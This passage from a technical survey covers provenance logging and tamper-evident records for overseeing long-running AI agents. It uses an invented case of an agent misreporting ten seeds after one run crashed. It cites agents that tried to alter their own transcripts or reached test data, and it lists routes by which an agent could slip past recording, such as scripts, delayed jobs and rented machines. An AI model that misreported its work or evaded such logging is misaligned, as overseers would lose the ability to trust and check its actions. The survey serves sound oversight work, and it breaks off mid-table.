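*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. It describes a research agent that saves a checkpoint of every action and a second AI agent that audits the checkpoints. People with access to the auditor reported findings that matched planted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. But the comparison group had neither the checkpoints nor the auditor, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a better record from that of an AI assistant.

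### Finding the missing tenth run

The invented run fits into both models, though in different forms.

| Part of the run | PROV-AGENT, as Flowcept stores it | Claim-aware profile |
|---|---|---|
| The plan for ten seeds per method | Arguments in the Workflow record | An individual of the kind "plan" |
| Each finished run of B | A Task with the method and seed as inputs, the score as output, and the status FINISHED | An experiment log, with the score attached |
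| B's crashed run | A Task with the status ERROR and an error message | An experiment log with a failed verdict, and an event that excludes it from the comparison |
| The 3.1-point difference | A Task that used 19 scores | A result derived from the score files |
| The report | Text in a model's reply | A draft, and a separate individual for each claim |

In Flowcept, the overseer can look for failed runs of B. Assuming that the operator named the training step `train_model`, the query, in the format given in Flowcept's *Provenance Querying*, would be:

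```
Flowcept.db.task_query(filter={
    "activity_id": "train_model",
    "used.method": "B",
    "status": "ERROR"
})
```

It returns one Task, with the tenth run's seed and error message. Flowcept's *Provenance Capture Methods* confirms that when a function stops with an error, the software still records the attempt and saves the message. The message gives the overseer a clue to the cause.

The query can also miss the run. If the training script handles the error itself and exits normally, the status will be FINISHED even though there is no score. If the machine loses power, the software may not write the record. And if the agent launched all ten seeds with one command, the harness may have stored a single Task for all ten. A safer query takes the ten seeds in the plan and lists those with no recorded score. It returns the tenth seed whether the run crashed, disappeared or never started,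 but it works only if the operator recorded the plan.

A small error in a query can also hide a run. Flowcept's guide to querying includes an example that filters for tasks with the status COMPLETED, while its description of the task record gives FINISHED as an example of a status. If an overseer searches for a status that the software never writes, the query returns an empty list, just as it would if no such runs existed. It helps to test the query first on a run it should return.

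To use either Flowcept query, the overseer must already suspect that something is wrong with the runs. The claim-aware profile allows a more general query that lists every claim in the final report that lacks support. A person or program must first split the agent's sentence into two claims. The first, "B beats A by 3.1 points", is bound to the two averages, and the checker marks it as supported. The second, "B's average covers ten seeds", is bound to B's score file, which has only nine scores, so the checker marks it as contradicted. The overseer can then search the discarded work for the missing run and the reason it was excluded.

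The profile fails if the extracted claims include only the 3.1 points and omit the seeds. Yin and colleagues require every final claim to have a binding, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label, but that rule can't apply to a claim nobody extracted. A badly chosen binding is just as harmful. If the agent binds "ten seeds" to its plan, the checker will find the number ten there and pass the claim. The operator should therefore require that any claim about what happened be bound to results.

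The Flowcept queries find the missing run directly, while the profile's query finds the false claim first and then the run. An operator can use both kinds of record, since Yin and colleagues designed theirs to work alongside existing logs and to convert into W3C's format. For example, Flowcept could record the twenty training runs, and the operator could add claim records only for the few statements in the final report.

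### How fine the detail should be

The overseer needs a separate record of each training run to see B's crash, but more detail isn't always better. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary log of tool calls already shows what each step used and generated. Finer logging can't show whether a result would have been different without a certain input, which requires replaying the run or changing the input and trying again. It also can't show whether evidence supports a claim, which takes judgement. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging at the step level and spending the rest of the budget on replay and careful checking of claims.

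*Provenance Records for Overseeing Long-Running AI Agents* makes an exception for tool calls that could do damage. For these, the harness has to track the source of each value that goes into the call. If an agent reads a web page and then sends an email, for example, the overseer may need to know whether the recipient's address came from the user or from the page, where an attacker could have planted it. A record of the two steps alone wouldn't show that.

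Finer detail would also help explain B's crash. If the harness saved the model's error after each pass through the training data, the overseer could see whether training had become unstable before the run stopped, even if the error message was unclear. These are only a few numbers per run. But Flowcept has a lightweight option for loops that holds all the measurements and sends them in one batch when the loop ends. If a run crashes halfway, the overseer might never receive the measurements that could help explain why.

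Operators could instead keep a plain log and work out the links later. *AgentTrails* (2026) does this by rebuilding a dependency graph from chronological logs of an agent's steps. The method revealed structure that the raw logs didn't show, but there is no reference set of correct links to measure it against. When a link is available to the harness during the run, storing it then is easier than guessing it afterwards.

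Yin and colleagues suggest recording in tiers: identifiers and hashes for most artifacts, full evidence bindings for selected claims, and more detail when an audit requires it. They consider the level of detail the hardest open question, since each field will have to decide which objects to record. An auditor can add detail later only about files the operator has kept. Queen and colleagues had complete checkpoints when their auditor discovered that the research agent had gained access to the test data. They identified the round in which this happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access, and reran the affected research.

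### Full content or hashes with pointers

For each artifact, the operator can store the full content or just a hash and a pointer to the file's location. Yin and colleagues ask for at least a reference and a hash. Storing only the hash and pointer saves space and keeps confidential data out of the record, and the hash can be used to detect changes to the file. But a pointer is useless once the file is gone, and many of the data sets and code repositories behind published notebooks have disappeared.

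Anderson, Lofstead and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEs*, address the opposite loss, in which the file survives but its record doesn't. Workflow systems usually keep provenance in a separate database, which people leave behind when they copy or archive the files. TRACEs puts the record inside each output instead. The team processed eight sets of *E. coli* DNA data with the same programs and got from 4 to 790 genetic variants. Using the embedded records, they traced the difference to the input data without running anything again. But a run that crashes before it produces any output leaves no file to hold the record, so the operator still needs a central log for oversight.

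In the invented case, the settings, scores, error messages, prompts and replies are all text and take up little space compared with trained models and data sets. They are also what the overseer is most likely to need, and the harness can't exactly recreate a lost model reply, so it makes sense to store them all in full. For the twenty trained models and the training data, a hash and a pointer should be enough, provided the operator keeps the files until the review is over.

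The record should show where the operator has left something out. Flowcept lets developers drop large inputs from the record, and the example in its documentation removes them without noting that they existed. Aryan and Ekaputra store a marker in place of each value they redact. Yin and colleagues require a redacted event to remain visible, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell private evidence from missing evidence. If the operator removed B's error log because it contained a password, the overseer should be able to see that there was a log, who removed it, and why.

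### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and the operator can store whatever part of it the model's provider returns. The main argument for storing this reasoning is that it may contain evidence found nowhere else. Suppose the invented agent wrote, just before its report, "Seed 7 crashed, but nine runs are close enough to ten." The stored prompt could show that the crash was in the agent's context, but only this sentence would show that the agent had noticed the crash and decided to leave it out. Such evidence would help answer Hu and colleagues' question about what each party knew. One of the PROV-AGENT queries also retrieves the model's reply to explain a decision.

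But the reasoning is only the model's own account. Wang and colleagues note that a model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. A fluent explanation can also mislead the overseer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* cites research showing that explanations can make people rely too heavily on AI output even when it is wrong. Reasoning also often repeats confidential material from the prompt, so storing it gives the operator more text to protect.

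On balance, the operator should keep the agent's reasoning, since it can be deleted later but can't be recovered if it was never saved. It belongs in a separate field, labelled as the model's own statement, and no link in the graph should rest on it alone. The overseer should give some statements more weight than others. If the agent admits that it left out a run, that is strong evidence that it did so knowingly, but if it doesn't mention the crash, that is weak evidence that it didn't know. If the agent attributes the crash to a full disk, the overseer can compare that with the error message from the crashed run, and should believe the error message if the two disagree.

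## Capturing the record and paying for it

An operator who has decided what the record should contain still has to choose which software will write it. The agent can keep notes, a wrapper can log each tool call, the harness can log everything that passes through it, or the operating system can log what programs do. *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors* (Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar choice for ordinary software. A program that reports its own provenance gives the most meaningful record, but only of itself. The operating system covers every program on the machine but records only processes and files. With an AI agent, the operator also has to consider how far the agent can influence each record.

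### Four places to capture a run

Suppose the invented agent writes a script called `run_all.sh` and uses it to start all ten training runs of method B with one command.

The agent's own notes can give the purpose of a step, as in "started B, seeds 1 to 10, to compare with A", which a log of files and processes can't. But the agent writes these notes itself, so they have the same weaknesses as its report. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) have the harness write every record in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

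A wrapper is code that runs around each tool call and saves the arguments and the result. The agent can't change an entry if the wrapper stores it out of the agent's reach, but the agent still chooses which tools to call and what to pass to them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape this kind of tracing, since it can run a script that starts other programs the wrapper doesn't record. The wrapper would save only the command and whatever text the script printed.

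The harness handles prompts, replies, summaries and saved memories as well as tool calls, so it can save the exact prompt behind the agent's report. Like the wrapper, it can't record what happens inside a script. An agent, or an attacker who has misled it, can also flood the harness with events or act through a channel the harness doesn't log. Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open.

The operating system can record what the script does. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. These requests are called system calls. A collector that records them would show `run_all.sh` starting ten training processes and nine of them writing a score. It wouldn't show why the tenth didn't, and it could match a process to a seed only if the seed appeared in the command or a file name. An agent with an ordinary user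 account can't turn such a collector off, but one with administrator rights might be able to. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has no control over the kernel.

Cui and colleagues compared Agent-Warden, their kernel-level collector, with Langfuse, a tool that traces model and tool calls. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. Langfuse recorded the activity inside the agent's application but not the later program. Agent-Warden captured the full chain of processes and files in all 30 repetitions of each configuration, though it didn't record prompts. Since the team designed the scenario to produce that chain, the result doesn't show how much of a real agent's activity Langfuse would miss.

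An overseer usually needs both views joined together. AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the model where they are unencrypted, and records system calls at the same time. It links an action to a model's reply if the action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants, if it followed within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or if it contained something from the reply, such as a file name.

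These links can fail when the work is delayed. Suppose the agent schedules `run_all.sh` for two in the morning, and its own process ends at midnight. The machine's scheduler then starts the script, hours after the reply that led to it. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, handle this by giving each exchange with the model an identifier. Their software attaches the identifier to every file that the agent's processes write, and passes it to any process that later opens or runs the file. In two case studies, the identifiers connected delayed actions to the exchanges that had caused them. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the software links unrelated events or misses real links. Over a three-day run, one identifier could spread to so many files that the overseer would learn little from it.

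### Recording eight state transfers

Shah and Kathrotia's design concentrates on the harness. They divide an agent's information among four stores: the working context, the full session history, the memory that persists between runs, and the environment of files, web pages and programs. A state transfer moves information between these stores or from one agent to another. It can let in unchecked content, lose information while rewriting it, or restore an earlier state only in part. Ordinary traces contain the prompts and tool calls but often omit what changed between them. Shah and Kathrotia list eight transfers and specify a record for each.

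| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output, a web page or a screenshot enters the context | The source, hash, and trust and sensitivity labels of each piece, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rule files, tool descriptions and saved memories | Their hashes, which rules a program enforces, and the decision to admit each memory |
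| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | Its sources and labels, who wrote it, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | The original entries, how much authority the merged entry has, and which entries it replaces |
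| Action | The agent changes something in its environment | The tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, time, approval, and number of times the agent has used that approval |
| Rollback | The harness returns to an earlier state | Identifiers for the restored files, transcript, memory and server cache, and any effects already committed |
| Delegation | The agent gives part of the task to another agent | The task, inputs and permissions passed on, and the results returned |

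The server running the model often caches intermediate results from text it has already processed. If the harness discards some messages but the server keeps their cached results, the discarded text can still affect the model's next reply. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open-weight models in which these cached results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request.

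For the invented report, the compaction record would be the most useful. If the older messages mentioned that seed 7 had crashed and the summary did not mention seed 7, a simple text comparison would list seed 7 as a dropped identifier. The overseer could then see when the crash left the agent's context, which would make an honest mistake more plausible.

Most of the checks are equally simple, such as comparing hashes or counting how often the agent has used an approval. Checking whether a summary preserved a user's instruction is harder, because the summary may reword it. This check takes another model call, and hostile text in the context can mislead the checking model too. Shah and Kathrotia therefore extract the user's constraints before any untrusted content arrives, and save the checker's prompt and output for a later auditor.

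### The test with planted faults

To test the design, Shah and Kathrotia built a version in Python and tried it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were clean, and half contained a planted fault. There were 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault:

- a hostile instruction in a tool's output, with a forged source
- a user constraint lost in compaction
- a saved memory that gained more authority than its source had
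- an approval that the agent used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

Shah and Kathrotia compared their records with two simpler logs, one containing only tool calls and the other following OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software. OpenTelemetry describes work as spans, each covering one operation from start to finish, and it has a set of spans for generative AI. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans include times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but leave out trust labels, the constraints lost in compaction, the origins of merged memories, the number of times an approval was used, and the link between a rollback and the server's cache.

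| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry lifecycle spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, no model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, full version | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

With the OpenTelemetry spans, the checker raised 70 alarms, of which 42 were false. The spans had no lasting record of approvals, so the checker flagged actions that a user had permitted. With the tool-call log, it raised no false alarms but missed 100 of the 120 faults. With the transfer records and no model-based check, it missed ten faults, and in all ten a summary had lost a constraint but kept every identifier. With the full version, which includes the model-based check, it missed two.

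Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the full record to see how often they could still find the step where the fault began. Their success rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the lineage of each piece of content, to 65.0% without the information about approvals and the server's cache, and to 83.3% without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite. Lineage is probably the best choice for an operator who can add only one of these to an existing log.

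The main weakness of the test is that Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records that catch them. Each kind of fault matches something their records were built to include, and several match something missing from the OpenTelemetry spans. The 98.3% is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it doesn't estimate the share of real failures an operator would catch. They could not use existing collections of failed runs because those lack the internal data the checks need. In a stronger test, outsiders who hadn't seen the list of records would plant the faults. Even then, zero false alarms in 120 clean runs would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 2.5%.

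None of the six faults was a false statement in a final report, either. The transfer records could help an overseer find out how the agent lost track of the crash, but the test doesn't show how often they would reveal that "ten seeds" was wrong. The comparison with OpenTelemetry is also about fields rather than file formats, since Shah and Kathrotia say existing tracing software could carry their records as spans.

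### How much time recording takes

Recording in the harness takes almost no time. Over 20,000 trials, seven of the eight transfers had median delays of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds (millionths of a second). The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the software had to compare identifiers across many messages. The Agent Flight Recorder, a tamper-evident log, adds a similar delay of about 48 microseconds per event.

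Suppose each call to the model takes five seconds and all eight transfers follow every call, which is far more than a real agent would need. The eight median transfer times add up to 193 microseconds, or about 0.004% of the call. If the agent called the model continuously for three days, it would make 51,840 calls, and the recording would add ten seconds. Model-based checks take longer. If the harness compacted the context 100 times and each check required another five-second call, the checks would add more than eight minutes, or about 0.2% of the three days. Shah and Kathrotia have not measured the overhead of such checks on real work.

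Recording at the operating-system level can be much slower. Grayson and colleagues identified 45 collectors from the literature and their own experience, and measured five of them on a range of programs. The table shows the extra running time for some of those programs.

| Program | fsatrace | CARE | strace | RR | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching biological sequences (BLAST) | 0% | 2% | 2% | 93% | 8% |
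| Data science notebook | 4% | 15% | 32% | 20% | 174% |
| Compiling code with gcc | 4% | 136% | 206% | 321% | 344% |
| Copying files | 37% | 641% | 380% | 232% | 5,791% |
| Average of all programs tested | 0% | 45% | 66% | 146% | 193% |

Collectors differ partly because they save different things. The program strace logs system calls, while CARE and ReproZip also copy the files a program used so that someone can run it again. RR stores the responses to system calls so that it can repeat the same execution.

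The slowdown varies between programs largely because some make system calls more often than others. Most of these collectors pause the program at a system call, switch to the collector, record some information and switch back. If that takes ten microseconds, a program that makes 100 calls a second takes 0.1% longer to run, while one that makes 50,000 takes 50% longer. Copying files consists almost entirely of system calls, whereas BLAST spends most of its time calculating, so most of the collectors barely slow BLAST. This calculation is only approximate, because Grayson and colleagues found that programs differed in more ways than a few simple rates could explain.

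The fastest of the five, fsatrace, avoids the pauses by replacing the standard library functions that programs use to access files. But it doesn't record when one program starts another, and a program can bypass it by making system calls directly. Grayson and colleagues consider the other four too slow to leave running all the time.

A collector inside the kernel can record more while slowing the system less. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues built one called CamFlow, described in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017). CamFlow increased the time to request a file's details by 100%, from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds. It increased the time to start a program by only 3%, from 287 to 296 microseconds, although the added time was 23 times as long. Short, frequent calls therefore slow down most in relative terms. Compiling the Linux kernel took 2% longer, and a simulated mail server that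 handled many small files took 11% longer. The largest slowdown in the application tests was for a Redis database operation, which ran at a 22% lower rate.

How much recording slows a program also depends on the hardware. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, tested Auditd, which collects events from Linux's audit system. It slowed the web server Nginx by an average of 226% but the encryption library OpenSSL by 2%. On a virtual machine with one processor core, Nginx slowed by 821%, compared with 11% on one with 32 cores. Auditd can use only one core, so on a machine with few cores it competes for processor time with the program it is recording. The security engineers Dong and colleagues surveyed wanted a slowdown below 3%. An operator using such a collector should at least give the agent's sandbox more than one core.

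Workflow systems record whole tasks instead of system calls, so the percentage slowdown depends on how long the tasks are. In *ProvLight*, Rosendo, Mattoso and colleagues (2023) tested two older tools, ProvLake and DfAnalyzer, on small devices with 600-megahertz processors. ProvLake slowed half-second tasks by 57% and five-second tasks by 6%, an almost fixed delay of about 0.3 seconds per task. Grouping 50 messages together cut the slowdown on half-second tasks to 2.4%, which shows that much of the delay came from sending data to a server. ProvLight compresses the data and sends it without making the task wait, which cut the slowdown to about 1.5% even without grouping. On ordinary cloud servers, all three tools slowed tasks by less than 2%. However, a crash can destroy grouped messages that are waiting to be sent, a drawback shared by Flowcept's lightweight option for loops.

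Kernel-level capture is well suited to AI agents because they spend much of their time waiting for a model. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% when Claude Code, a coding agent, worked on three programming tasks. On similar tasks, Bao and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.5% to 8.0% for AgentLoupe and 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight. These are averages of only three to five runs, and Bao and colleagues expect variation in the network and the number of model calls to be much larger than the overhead on longer tasks. Agent-Warden had an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5% on an artificial workload that created processes and files in quick succession, with no model calls to wait for.

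In the invented case, training a model is mostly calculation, so a kernel-level collector should slow it very little. The collector would slow training more if the script read its data from millions of small files. The operator can measure the slowdown by timing one run with the collector on and one with it off.

### How much storage it takes

The records in Shah and Kathrotia's test averaged 524 bytes, so the records for a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte. Even the exaggerated three-day run above, with eight transfers after each of its 51,840 calls, would produce 217 megabytes. The records are small because they are mainly identifiers, labels and hashes, with pointers to the full content.

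The full content takes more space, and the amount depends on how the harness stores it. Suppose a prompt averages 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), at about four bytes per token. Saving the whole prompt at every call would take 400 megabytes per thousand calls. But most of each prompt repeats the previous one. If each call adds 2,000 new tokens and the harness stores every message once, a thousand calls take eight megabytes. The harness can then record each prompt as a list of message hashes, which an overseer can use to rebuild the exact text.

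Screenshots are larger and can't be taken later, because the page or window will have changed. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand transfers with full screenshots take up between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes. They suggest saving only the relevant part of the screen or the differences between successive images, but cropping could remove a warning message that the agent ignored.

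System-level records are also large. Three public data sets used by Dong and colleagues each cover one computer for 11 days and average between 0.7 and 5.6 gigabytes a day, or about 2 to 17 gigabytes over three days. An operator can reduce this by recording selectively. When Pasquier and colleagues set CamFlow to ignore folders and permission checks, the data recorded from fetching a web page fell by 20%.

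A single run's records would fit on an ordinary laptop. At a million runs a day, with a thousand transfers each, the transfer records would take up half a terabyte daily. Full screenshots could take up a thousand times as much, so an operator at that scale has to decide which to keep and for how long.

### Why complete capture is hard

A provenance record is complete if it contains everything relevant. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) explains that a missing event can break the chain between a result and its source. A collector should therefore sit at a point that every relevant event must pass through, which security engineers call complete mediation. CamFlow uses the points where Linux already checks permissions. This is a sensible choice, but CamFlow's developers had no proof that it captured everything. Other researchers found that some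 information flows bypassed those points, and the developers had to write a patch for Linux.

Two collectors may record the same event differently. *ProvMark* (Chan, Pasquier and colleagues, 2019) tested three collectors, CamFlow, SPADE and OPUS, using pairs of small programs that were identical except for one system call. It recorded both programs with each collector and subtracted one graph from the other, which left that collector's representation of the call.

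Renaming a file produced three different graphs. SPADE created one node for the old name and one for the new, with a link between them. OPUS created about a dozen nodes. CamFlow added the new name to the file, and the old name did not appear in its graph. If the invented agent renamed B's score file from `scores_partial` to `scores_final`, a query for a link between the two names could find one in SPADE's graph and return nothing from CamFlow's, although both had recorded the change.

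Each collector also missed some events by default. OPUS did not record file reads or writes, so it could not show whether the averaging script had read B's scores. CamFlow did not record the creation of symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. SPADE recorded only successful system calls, so an overseer would not learn that an agent had tried to overwrite a protected file and failed. Some gaps came from settings or bugs. For example, one of SPADE's filters had no effect because it looked for a property under the wrong name. These results apply to versions from 2019, but they show why an operator should test a collector instead of relying on its description.

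The newer collectors for AI agents have gaps as well. Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through pipes, shared memory or network connections. It also loses its labels when the machine restarts, which could easily happen during a three-day run. Its rules can create false links too. When a program ends, Agent-Warden marks the parent program that started it as influenced by it, even if the parent ignored the output.

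### Covering every route

For most operators, the main constraint will be the work of covering every route by which the agent can act. Slowdown becomes the main problem only when a slow collector records programs that make many system calls, and storage becomes the main problem mainly with screenshots or very large numbers of runs. An operator can solve either problem with a better collector, a larger machine or a shorter retention period, but none of these helps with an action taken where nothing was recording.

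If the invented agent had rented a second machine for the five poor training runs, a collector on the first machine would have recorded a network connection but not the runs. The harness would have missed them too if a script had rented the machine and started the training. The record has similar gaps when an agent changes a document on a website, sends work to another company's agent, or leaves a job with an outside scheduling service.

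The operator can close some of these routes before the run. For example, it can block all network traffic except through a proxy that logs every request, and keep the password for renting machines in a tool that starts a collector on each new machine. This takes engineering work and makes the agent less flexible. If the proxy allows only listed websites, the agent may be unable to install a library it needs, so someone has to review exceptions during the run.

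Chan and colleagues' method can then help the operator find the routes it forgot. Before the agent starts, a test program can write a file, start a delayed job, contact an outside server and launch a second agent, and the operator can check that each action appears in the record. The operator should repeat the test after every change to the harness or its tools, because a new tool can open a route that the existing collectors don't cover.

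Operators will still be unable to inspect some routes. For example, a company that sells access to a model may not let customers see the server's cache. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness flag this in the rollback record, so an overseer can tell that the cache's state is unknown. An operator can do the same for any route it knows about but can't record, such as a website that the agent may edit but whose logs are unavailable.

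## Protecting the record from later changes

Once the harness has captured a run, the operator has to keep the record unchanged. The agent, an intruder who breaks into the operator's machines, or the operator itself might try to alter it.

Of those who might change the record, the agent is the easiest to stop. The harness can do this without cryptography by writing the record to storage that the agent has no permission to change. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had tried to alter their own transcripts. The investigators saw no successful change to an existing entry but could not rule one out.

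An intruder may gain enough control to edit any file on the machine that holds the log. The operator can't always prevent this but can make the edits detectable with a signed hash chain.

The operator is the hardest party to guard against because it controls both the storage and the signing keys. It could write a new log and sign that one. To guard against this, someone outside the company can hold a commitment, a short value computed from the log that doesn't reveal its contents. If the operator later presents a different log, it won't match the commitment.

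Common tracing tools provide none of this cryptographic protection. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that could show whether someone had altered a stored trace.

### How a hash chain works

The content hashes described earlier come from a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a word or a terabyte. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

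In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows three entries from the invented run, with made-up four-character hashes. Someone has changed the text of entry 2 to "B, seed 7: score 74.1".

| Entry | Original text | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Original hash of the entry | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, seed 6: score 74.3 | 0000 | a3f1 | a3f1 |
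| 2 | B, seed 7: crashed | a3f1 | 5d08 | 1c77 |
| 3 | B, seed 8: score 73.9 | 5d08 | e92b | e92b |

An overseer who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 1c77, but entry 3 still contains 5d08, so the overseer knows something has changed. Putting 1c77 into entry 3 would remove this mismatch but also change the hash of entry 3. The rewritten chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in e92b. Anyone who had kept a copy of e92b could detect the change, which would not be visible from the rewritten chain alone. The last hash therefore commits to every entry in the chain.

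The program that creates a record's hash and the program that checks it must hash the same bytes. If one writes a score as 74.1 and the other writes it as 74.10, the hashes will differ even though nobody has tampered with the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats a fixed number format, time format and field order as part of the record's security.

### Signatures and forward integrity

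The operator digitally signs the last hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This one signature also covers all the earlier entries.

Some systems instead use a message authentication code, a kind of hash that is created and checked with the same secret key. Such codes are faster than signatures, but anyone able to check one can also create one. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls and uses these codes to identify the user behind each message. The gateway holds the users' keys, so the codes can't convince an outsider who distrusts the operator, as Kodathala acknowledges.

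An intruder who finds a key on the logging machine can use it to authenticate false entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protect the older entries by changing the key after each one. The logging machine shares its starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After writing an entry, it hashes the current key to get the next one and erases the old one:

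```
next key = H(current key)
```

If an intruder takes over the machine after entry 500, they will find only the key for entry 501. They can calculate all the later keys but can't reverse the hash to recover the earlier ones, so they can't forge the first 500 entries. The trusted machine has the starting key, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log. If the intruder deletes old entries, the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

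The cryptographers Bellare and Yee formally defined this property as forward integrity. It covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in, because afterwards the intruder controls what goes into the log. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

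They consider their method worthwhile only when the logging machine lacks a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted one. With such a connection, it can send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. Most agents that run in a data centre could do this, so keeping a copy on a separate machine is usually the simpler defence. Keys that change over time are more useful for an agent that works offline for long periods.

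### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an overseer has to process every entry after that entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the example of a log with 80 million events, where checking a randomly chosen event might require 800 megabytes of data. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needs 3 kilobytes.

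A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four events, it works like this:

```
h1, h2, h3, h4 = the hashes of events 1 to 4
h12  = H(h1, h2)
h34  = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The root is a commitment to all four events. To prove that event 3 is in the tree, the operator gives the overseer the event and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h4 and h12. The overseer hashes event 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get the root. If the result matches the root that an outsider has held since the run, event 3 was in the log and nobody has changed it.

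The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Six levels hold only 64 events and seven hold 128, so a proof for one event out of 100 needs seven 32-byte hashes, or 224 bytes. For one event out of a million, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof also lets an overseer check the entry for B's crash without reading the other 99 events, some of which might contain confidential data.

An inclusion proof applies to only one version of the log. An operator could publish a root on Monday, change Monday's entries, and publish a new root on Tuesday that covers the changed entries. Crosby and Wallach therefore add a second kind of proof, which other designs call a consistency proof. It shows that the later log contains everything in the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

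Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine is honest until someone takes it over, but Crosby and Wallach don't trust it at any point. Their design is therefore better suited to cases where the operator is the suspect. It detects tampering only if auditors collect the roots, compare them with one another and ask for proofs, and at least one auditor has to be honest.

The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. The exaggerated three-day run used earlier to estimate the overhead of recording would produce 414,720 records, an average of fewer than two a second.

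### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside commitment in a prototype for AI agents. Each event has eight fields:

- **Intent:** the tool and arguments that the model proposed
- **Policy evaluation:** the rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdicts
- **Human approval:** who approved the action, when, and what the software showed them
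- **Execution:** the exact command or call that ran
- **Effects:** the result, the change it made, or the error
- **Context provenance:** the sources and earlier outputs that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment
- **Code provenance:** hashes of the agent's program and tools
- **Delegation provenance:** which other agent requested the action, and with what authority

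In the invented case, B's crash would appear as an error under "effects". The recorder omits the model's reasoning because the form of reasoning varies between models, logging it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. An operator that keeps the reasoning could include its hash in the event.

The recorder groups events into epochs, usually of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then hashes the tree's root together with the previous epoch's final value, so a missing epoch leaves a gap. It publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Publishing a commitment this way is called anchoring.

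Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the agent's machine and then tampers with the log. The attacker might edit, delete or reorder entries, or fork the log by showing different histories to different people. The design protects entries from before the takeover if at least one of three conditions holds: the blockchain remains available and unchanged, the verifiers' keys and any outside monitors remain secure, or a copy of the log exists on another machine.

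The team tested the recorder mainly on simulated agents that made between 100 and 10,000 tool calls, with 30 runs for each setup. They also measured its overhead on five real traces from a coding agent, with 38 events in total. In the largest simulation, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close an epoch and sign its blockchain transaction.

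Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices, so the actual cost will vary with fees. At the lower price, the exaggerated three-day run would cost less than $10. Larger epochs cost less but leave recent entries exposed for longer. At one event a second, an epoch of 100 events takes 100 seconds to close, and an epoch of 1,000 takes nearly 17 minutes.

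To test detection, the team tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions for each type of change.

| Type of change | Detected with hash chain only | Detected with chain and Merkle trees | Detected with blockchain anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
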